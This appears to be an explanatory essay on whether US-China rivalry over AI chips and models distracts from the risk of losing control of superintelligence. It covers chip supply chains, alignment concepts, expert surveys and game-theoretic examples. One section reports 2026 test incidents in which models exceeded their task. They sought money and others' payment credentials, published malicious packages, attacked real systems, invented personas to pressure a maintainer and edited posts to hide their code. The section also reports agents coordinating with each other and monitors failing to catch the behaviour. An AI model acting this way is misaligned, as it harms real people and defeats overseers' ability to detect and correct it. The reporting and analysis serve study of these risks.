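# Is US-China rivalry over AI chips and models a distraction from the risks of superintelligence?

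## AI chips, AI models and the risk of losing control

The United States and China compete over the specialised chips that artificial intelligence (AI) systems need and the leading models that companies train and run on those chips. The American government began to restrict China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and both governments now treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. Some researchers and writers think this contest distracts from a larger danger. They expect companies in one country or the other to build an AI far more capable than any human, perhaps soon. Nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control, and they argue that if control fails, it will matter little which country built it.

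### From chips to capability

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers start with random parameters. A computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model can write, program and reason. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and AI chips do many thousands of these calculations at once. The processing power they supply is usually called compute.

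By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training run would take nearly 500 years on one chip and about 17 days on 10,000.

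More compute has so far made AI models more capable, and fairly predictably. A model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute and data. Returns diminish, so each further step costs several times as much as the last, but developers have kept spending. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the compute behind leading models has grown exponentially for decades. Finished models need chips too, because the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a country's power to depend on both the quality of its models and the number of chips it has to run them. Capability also depends on training methods, since better methods achieve the same results with less compute, and they spread more easily than hardware.

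Very few companies can make the hardware. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading AI chips but owns no factories for them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, supply almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and engineers need many years of production experience to learn how to make working chips reliably. China has capable chip designers, including Huawei, but cannot buy ASML's best machines.

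Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age because both are scarce physical inputs that states can track and withhold. The comparison explains why the US-China rivalry came to focus on chips and why Taiwan matters so much to it.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that is far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) also includes respect for the limits people have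 set in its definition of alignment. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system whose actions matter greatly.

People could lose control of an AI model even if it is not malicious, partly because developers do not specify its goals directly. They reward behaviour that scores well, and the score only approximates what they want. A coding model rewarded when its programs pass tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking.

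The other source of trouble is that very different goals call for the same means, an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system that plans ahead and pursues a single goal is, for nearly any goal, more likely to reach it if it keeps running than if somebody turns it off. The system therefore has a reason to avoid being turned off, even without a fear of death or a built-in wish to survive. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other machines, since these improve its chances too. A weak system that acts on such reasons is a nuisance, but a superintelligent one might succeed, and people would not get a second attempt at specifying the goal.

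The argument depends on what kind of system training produces in practice. A system that gives real weight to human permission, or whose task ends in an hour, has much less reason to resist. Until recently, theory and staged experiments were almost the only evidence of what training produces.

### What happened in the tests of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during security tests. In September Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a detailed assessment of four such incidents. In each, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

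The worst case involved a model named Claude Mythos 5, which set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and credentials leaked from one of them gave the model access to a real security company's database. Nobody had given Mythos 5 a goal involving money. It looked for money because money would help it with a test question, which is a small-scale example of the pattern Bostrom described.

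Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to operational error, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet around them was simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points midway through the record, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and had reasoned with a bias toward whatever let them continue. Its tests before release had not revealed the problem. One type of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because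 it also found the reasoning convincing.

AISI had its own incident in July, which was in some ways more troubling. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a figure from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files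 it had left. Anthropic had taken some comfort from the absence of concealment and coordination in its own four cases, but the AISI incident involved some of both.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution. But the behaviour also appeared in runs where the model had what it needed. No agent tried to break out of AISI's own test environment. A human maintainer had refused the code, AISI found no resulting harm, and staff shut everything down within about an hour of discovering the behaviour.

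Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tried to find out what would have stopped the model. They took the summary of its own work that Mythos 5 relied on just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For each edited summary, they both asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm and let it continue the task in a simulation. With about four added facts, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with sixteen, it attacked in every sample in the simulation. When the researchers also inserted a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

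Six of the seven models in this experiment, including models from OpenAI, showed some version of the gap between what they answered and what they did. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but perhaps partly because they more often recognised that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

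Nobody lost control of an AI in these incidents, in the sense relevant here, because the models stuck to their tasks and people stopped them or could have. But the incidents weaken the hope that a model which answers questions about harm correctly will still act on those answers thirty hours into a difficult job.

### How large the risk is, and how soon

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's broader case that its models are safe enough to use. Among its main claims are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of their behaviour, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from lesser kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case in October for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes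 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not.

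If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that protection will weaken as the models improve. How fast they improve depends partly on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot check much of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

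Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time left until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years. Many people now expect it within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

The shortest forecasts rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, the improved AI does so faster, and superintelligence follows AGI within years or months. A standard economic model of research helps show what this requires. If AI does all the research, the growth rate of AI software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A* raised to the power (λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β but slows down if λ is smaller, even with AI doing all the research.

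Sceptics think the second case more likely. In his 2025 paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas generally get harder to find and that growth runs into bottlenecks. If AI did 80 per cent of the research process instantly, but the other 20 per cent, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, took as long as before, the whole process would be only five times faster, however clever the AI. The political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre add that even a brilliant design must go through procurement, production and adoption before it has a large effect.

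These arguments are serious, and nobody has measured λ and β well enough to settle them. However, they concern how soon superintelligence might arrive more than whether people could control it. A slower path would give people more warning and more time to work on alignment, but they would still have to solve it.

Surveys show that experts disagree widely and that concern extends well beyond a fringe. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled researchers in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050, with superintelligence within 30 years after that. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median estimate gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Asked how likely future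 AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, one group of 1,321 gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also reports. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean.

Individual estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes part of this spread to limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety among many of the AI experts it surveyed.

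The 2023 figures are old for this field, and more recent statements are more pessimistic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The same month, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent, according to CBS News. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The risk estimates can't be checked against any record of past superintelligences, and the people who volunteer an estimate may differ from those who don't. But the statements and the survey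 do show that many of the people who know the technology best take the danger seriously.

### Timeline of the rivalry

- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: The United States tightens the rules to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market.
- November 2023: Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, at a summit in Britain.
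- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for their first government talks on AI.
- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- November 2024: A commission of the US Congress recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that comes close to the best American ones.
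- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- October 2025: Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.
- Autumn 2026: American and Chinese leaders hold further summits.

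## What it means to call the rivalry a distraction

People who call the US-China rivalry a distraction from the risks of superintelligence make at least four different claims. The first is that governments spend their time and political effort on the wrong problem. The second is that which country leads matters less than whether anyone stays in control of AI. The third is that the rivalry makes loss of control more likely. The fourth is that companies and politicians use the rivalry as a pretext to avoid regulation. A person can believe any one of these without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

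### Attention

*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xin said in September that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention, and that safety, governance and long-term risks might lose out. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. China has an interest in the claim, because Washington would probably let it buy better chips if containment were less of a worry. Xin added that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages or constrain other countries' development, which is more or less what American export controls aim to do. He may still be right about Washington's attention, but his opinion is weak evidence for the claim.

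American politicians' own words are better evidence. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collects several statements from that autumn. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed guardrails, but said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and warned against losing the American edge over China.

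Quotations like these show what politicians think will persuade people. Establishing that the rivalry displaces safety would take evidence that officials give safety less of their time, hearings and budgets when they give China more. Some evidence also counts against a simple trade-off. In early September a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduced Coxon's post, which had by then drawn 170 million views, and called this the week that AI safety hit the big time. Politicians talked constantly about beating China that same month, and President Xi visited Washington two weeks later. Public interest in the two subjects can evidently rise together, though this doesn't show that legislation on both can.

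*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) offers a subtler version, in which talk about who is winning the race justifies spending and restrictions that people then cite as proof that there is a race. The paper compares how the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek's R1 model, which was trained on the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. American officials treated R1's success as a sign that US export controls leaked and needed tightening, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua took it to mean that the controls had failed. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and users of the American site Reddit talked mostly about Nvidia's share price.

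The circle Liu and Widder describe is plausible. But a study of how people discussed one model cannot rule out a real contest, and a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip lacks that chip however people describe the situation. Liu and Widder think the race frame crowds out basic questions about AI in general, and superintelligence is not their main concern. Their article therefore supports only half of the attention claim, that people are focused on the wrong thing, and does not argue that they should focus on loss of control instead.

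### Priority

The sharpest argument over the priority claim was with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that companies in democracies should slow down, but only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If companies slowed more, he wrote, those projects could pull ahead and would then take alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoided disaster, he argued, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

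In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a lead would consist of. One country might have the best model at mathematics while the other has more factories, robots and trained engineers, and either could lose its advantage at the next model release. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack, and that ranking one place higher on a leaderboard would not win a war.

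Bauschard then argues that a lead in models is one advantage among many unless AI outweighs minerals, energy, manufacturing and alliances. If AI is that powerful, he asks, "why should we assume the United States will still control it?" He thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then, in the same essay, treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon.

This is a good objection, but it overlooks the possibility that an AI system might be strong enough to decide a war and still do what its owners tell it. A swarm of drones could beat every existing defence without being superintelligent. How much it matters who leads therefore depends partly on how wide the gap is between AI that can win wars and AI that nobody can control. If the gap is narrow, or the world crosses it in a few months, Bauschard is close to right. If crossing it takes ten years, a great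 deal could happen before anyone builds AI that nobody can control.

The priority claim would also be weaker if some developers were much more careful than others, because who leads would then affect the chance of staying in control. Amodei thinks American companies are more careful. The test incidents of 2026 give his view little support, because the models that attacked real systems were American. But they do not show that Chinese developers are more careful, since the disclosures came from American companies and a British institute.

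Even someone fully convinced that controlling superintelligence comes first still has to consider China. Smith, who takes the extinction warnings seriously, argues that Chinese leaders need to be properly frightened too, because caution in one country would leave the other free to build superintelligence.

### Aggravation

Rendall and colleagues, who make the fullest academic case against racing, argue that a race to AGI or superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war by speeding up the automation of weapons, making the balance of power harder to judge and leaving each side afraid of falling behind. And people might lose control of AI altogether, in which case "AI itself wins the race". They regard the first two as versions of dangers familiar from past arms races, and the third as new and possibly far worse.

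Their argument about loss of control starts from the idea that it is quicker and easier to build AGI without worrying about safety than to build it safely. If both sides care enormously about being first, several things are likely to follow:

- The world has less time to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives.
- Money and people move from safety research to making models more capable.
- American and Chinese researchers find it harder to work together on safety.
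- Secrecy grows, so outsiders cannot properly debate the risks.
- Developers loosen restraints on their models, and politicians resist regulation for fear of losing ground.

Careful developers might not be able to compensate for careless ones. If ten groups each judge whether a system is safe to build, the one that underestimates the danger most may go ahead while the other nine wait. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This spread supports their worry, but it also limits what ending the US-China rivalry could achieve, because most of those countries are neither the United States nor China.

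An imagined race can do some of this damage too. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, written in the months after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, drew a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American leaders wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in nuclear missiles, and they responded by building many more. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence yet, but they fear that American talk of a race could prompt it to start.

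If the rivalry makes superintelligence more dangerous, "distraction" is an awkward word for it, because the sensible response to a distraction is to ignore it, and ignoring a cause of the danger would be a serious mistake. Someone who thinks the rivalry raises the risk of losing control has to study chips, the size of the American lead and Chinese intentions closely, since these affect how hard each side pushes. Two of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe are dangers of the rivalry itself and would remain serious even if alignment were easy. They recommend managing the rivalry, partly by sharing safety research. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because neither side gained if the other lost control of its arsenal.

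To support the aggravation claim, one would need cases in which a company cut its testing short, or a government dropped a safety rule, because of China and would not otherwise have done so. That last condition is hard to establish because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete fiercely with each other and might cut the same corners if China had no AI industry. Rendall and colleagues name market competition alongside an arms race as a reason for developers to loosen restraints. Their account of the incentives is persuasive, but it deals mostly with what a race would be likely to do, and less with how much of the present haste comes from China.

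### Pretext

In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Chris Hyams (2026) calls the argument that America must race China a "self-serving con". Hyams ran the jobs website Indeed and now sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fundraising group that supports AI regulation, so he has a stake in the debate too. He says the real threat is accelerationism, the belief that developing technology as fast as possible is good in itself. He says accelerationists realised that voters would not accept "delay is murder" as a reason to reject safety rules, so they argued that America must beat China instead. He thinks this distracts people from the existential risk of superintelligence, but also from AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health, from disinformation and from authoritarian surveillance.

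Hyams offers two pieces of evidence about motive. The loudest supporters of rapid development have money in it, and the administration that warns about China has also reopened sales of Nvidia chips to China. The money alone proves little, since people often sincerely believe what profits them. The chip sales are stronger evidence, because people who fear a rival do not usually sell it what it needs. Still, an official might fear Chinese AI and also think that selling China second-best chips keeps its companies dependent on American suppliers. In November, two months after Hyams wrote, the administration tightened the rules again, which is at least some evidence that its warnings are sincere.

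Amodei does not fit the pretext claim well, because someone who wanted only to escape regulation would be unlikely to publish an essay calling for slower AI development. But the limit he places on any slowdown also protects his company's position, and an outsider cannot tell from the essay how much that influenced him.

But showing that China is a pretext would not show that China is harmless, because an insincere argument can still be sound. Hyams seems to recognise this, because he also argues that the United States has room to slow down. Chinese companies own an estimated 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. He says much of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. So if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones probably would too. These arguments are better than the accusation of bad faith. Even by Amodei's rule,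 a larger American lead allows a longer slowdown.

### The argument in numbered steps

Most of the 2026 commentary fits into a single argument with four premises and a conclusion, each of which can be examined separately.

1. There is a serious chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence. *How much weight can the surveys and the test incidents bear?*
2. Loss of control would harm everyone, whichever country built the system. *Does it matter who builds superintelligence first?*
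3. Government policy centres on winning. *Are the United States and China really racing to superintelligence?*
4. Policy that centres on winning displaces work on safety or makes the danger worse. *Has competition with China weakened safety policy, what does game theory predict about racing and pausing, and what do chip controls do to the risk?*
5. Therefore governments should change their priorities and put control of superintelligence ahead of winning. *Could they do so safely, given nuclear deterrence, the threat of sabotage and the difficulty of checking what a rival is doing?*

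The pretext claim does not appear because the strength of the argument does not depend on whether politicians who mention China are sincere. Step 4 uses both the attention and aggravation claims, though either would be enough.

Step 2 is easy to misread. An uncontrolled superintelligence would almost certainly be as dangerous to its makers as to their enemies, but some builders may be more likely than others to lose control. Someone who believes both could conclude that the way to stay in control is for the more careful country to win.

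The conclusion also assumes that a change of priorities would help, which the premises do not establish. A government might agree that loss of control is its greatest danger and still not know what to fund, or it might expect a rival to exploit any restraint. Bauschard, for example, rejects most of the case for racing but still wants the United States to keep pace with China in drones, cyber defence and much else.

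### A chip ban that slows a reckless rival

Suppose that the first developer to build superintelligence decides what happens to everyone. A careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and a reckless one has a 30 per cent chance. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 20 per cent. If the careful developer's country then bans chip sales to the reckless developer's country, and this raises the careful developer's chance of being first to 75 per cent, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30).

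The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a policy meant purely to beat a rival can reduce the risk of losing control. The officials behind the ban might never have thought about superintelligence. If the attention claim is right, they were focused on the wrong problem, but they still did some good. The priority claim also needs amending, because in this example who leads matters for the risk of losing control.

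But this benefit is easily lost. If the same determination to win makes the careful developer hurry, and its chance of losing control doubles to 20 per cent, the overall risk is 22.5 per cent, higher than with no ban. Whether a ban helps therefore depends on what the leading country does with its extra time, and officials who think only about winning have little reason to spend that time on safety.

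In mid-November 2026, the Trump administration issued rules to address a well-known gap in the controls that let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify the end users. Chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives national security and American technological leadership as the reasons. Despite the title, nothing in it concerns loss of control. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for all AI, and the announcement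 uses it for ordinary AI chips.

The rule therefore supports the view that policy centres on winning. It is harder to explain as a pretext for avoiding regulation, because it is a regulation and reduces American chipmakers' sales. However, it does not limit how fast American companies build AI models. Whether it makes the world safer depends on facts that the announcement does not cover, above all whether Chinese developers are more reckless than American ones.

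### A summit called because of the rivalry

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 seems at first to refute the attention claim. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to open a communication channel for serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Friendly governments would have had little need for such a channel. The rivalry had put AI on both presidents' agendas and given them a reason to discuss its dangers.

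But the name of the dialogue proves very little. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that the two sides had simply agreed to use Trump's term. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump had written beforehand that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups for keeping disputes from escalating.

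The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also insisted that competition would not affect this agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The agreement is worth having, but it concerns how governments use AI systems that obey them and would not help much with a system that had stopped obeying anyone. The leaders were further apart on regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

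Some people in Beijing seem to have the larger danger in mind. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that same week that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view more than a change of policy. But a warning in the Party's own journal is harder to dismiss as a message for American readers than a quotation in the Global Times.

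The summits are evidence that attention to China doesn't always come at the expense of attention to AI risk. The rivalry could still aggravate that risk, since a rivalry can create a danger and then a channel for managing it, as the Cold War did. The two hard cases also conflict. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs would strain improved US-China relations. A ban that slows a reckless rival may therefore make it less willing to discuss the danger that would justify the ban.

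## Whether it matters who builds superintelligence first

The argument's second premise, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone whichever country built it, is hard to dispute, but it only covers the case in which control fails. Most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought that extinction or permanent disempowerment was possible but unlikely. If they are right, any superintelligence that gets built will probably obey someone, and who that is may matter enormously.

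Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this reply in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei has made a similar case in several essays since. Both fear a permanent dictatorship and military defeat, and both also want a lead because it would give whoever holds it time to be careful.

### A dictatorship that nobody can overthrow

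Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers willing to shoot and police willing to arrest their neighbours, and sometimes they refuse. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove this dependence. A single leader could command robotic soldiers and police that always obeyed, while other AI systems used nearly perfect lie detection to check every citizen for dissent. Such a dictatorship might never end, unlike all past ones.

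In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes that a powerful AI might break into almost any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government. It could then find groups of disloyal people before they grew. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

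If so, it is less clear how an American victory would help. A Chinese government that came second could still use its own AI to repress its own people. Amodei accepts this and says that even a stable balance of power might leave the world divided into autocratic blocs that nobody inside could overthrow. He hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit such abuses, but doing so would mean interfering in how a nuclear power governs itself.

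The fear of dictatorship gives people outside China a reason to race only if the dictatorship would spread beyond China. How a government treats its own citizens is some evidence of how it would treat foreigners, but it doesn't prove that the government wants to rule them. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Party's intentions. He bases his argument on the poor record of dictators and the chance that a mistake could never be corrected.

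### From a technical lead to military coercion

Aschenbrenner's main example of what a lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, had had plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

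He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If technology advances ten years in every calendar year, a lead of two or three years amounts to 20 or 30 years of technological progress, about the gap between the coalition and Iraq.

Amodei compares a war between a country with superintelligence and a country without it to a war between humans and mice. He also worries that a lead could grow by itself, because each generation of AI helps design the next. Both he and Aschenbrenner doubt that nuclear weapons would reliably protect the country that fell behind.

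By the same arithmetic, a two-month lead at ten times the normal rate of progress is worth only 20 months, and armies often face rivals whose equipment is two years newer. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress were much faster than that. Aschenbrenner thinks it might be, because in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

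But a very fast intelligence explosion would also leave developers the least time to check each new system before it built the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that an explosion therefore does not guarantee anyone a decisive advantage, because a state has that advantage only if it controls the AI that provides it. (They and Rendall later wrote the paper on the triple risk of a race.) Faster AI improvement makes a small lead more valuable but also makes the leader less likely to stay in control.

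### A lead as time to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously, and thinks it is another reason to be ahead. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its compute to alignment research. He thinks this could depend on whether the lead is two years or two months. With two months, he expects the leader to rush ahead for fear of being overtaken.

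He has little hope for a treaty, at least in the early stages. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by building it first, so each would be tempted to break the agreement. He would rather the United States build it first and then enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries accepted limits in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, an arrangement backed by American military power.

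Amodei also describes a lead as a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains why he now wants to use some of it. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that current models are worth studying, and that one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

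He also changed his mind because in 2026 AI started to speed up AI development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

This is the only one of the three reasons that should appeal to someone who cares only about loss of control. But by Amodei's own rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. A lead of several months does not allow a delay of two years, so for a delay that long Amodei needs either chip controls to widen the lead or an agreement under which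 China slows down too.

### An example with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a government values superintelligence under its own control at 1, superintelligence under a rival's control at 0, and loss of control at −*L*. If it races, it has an 80 per cent chance of being first, and there is a 20 per cent risk that whoever is first loses control. If it is cautious, those figures fall to 60 per cent and 10 per cent.

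- **Racing:** the chance of being first and staying in control is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the expected value is 0.64 − 0.2*L*.
- **Caution:** the chance is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the expected value is 0.54 − 0.1*L*.

Caution is better when *L* is greater than 1, meaning that the drop in value from a rival's success to loss of control is larger than the drop from one's own success to the rival's. If loss of control scores 0 and one's own controlled success scores 100, caution is better when the rival's success scores more than 50.

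This is why it matters so much whether a dictatorship would be permanent. If a rival's victory meant a world led by something like today's Chinese government, most people would probably score it well above 50, because loss of control could mean extinction. They might be less sure if it meant permanent totalitarian rule over everyone.

The answer also moves with each of the probabilities:
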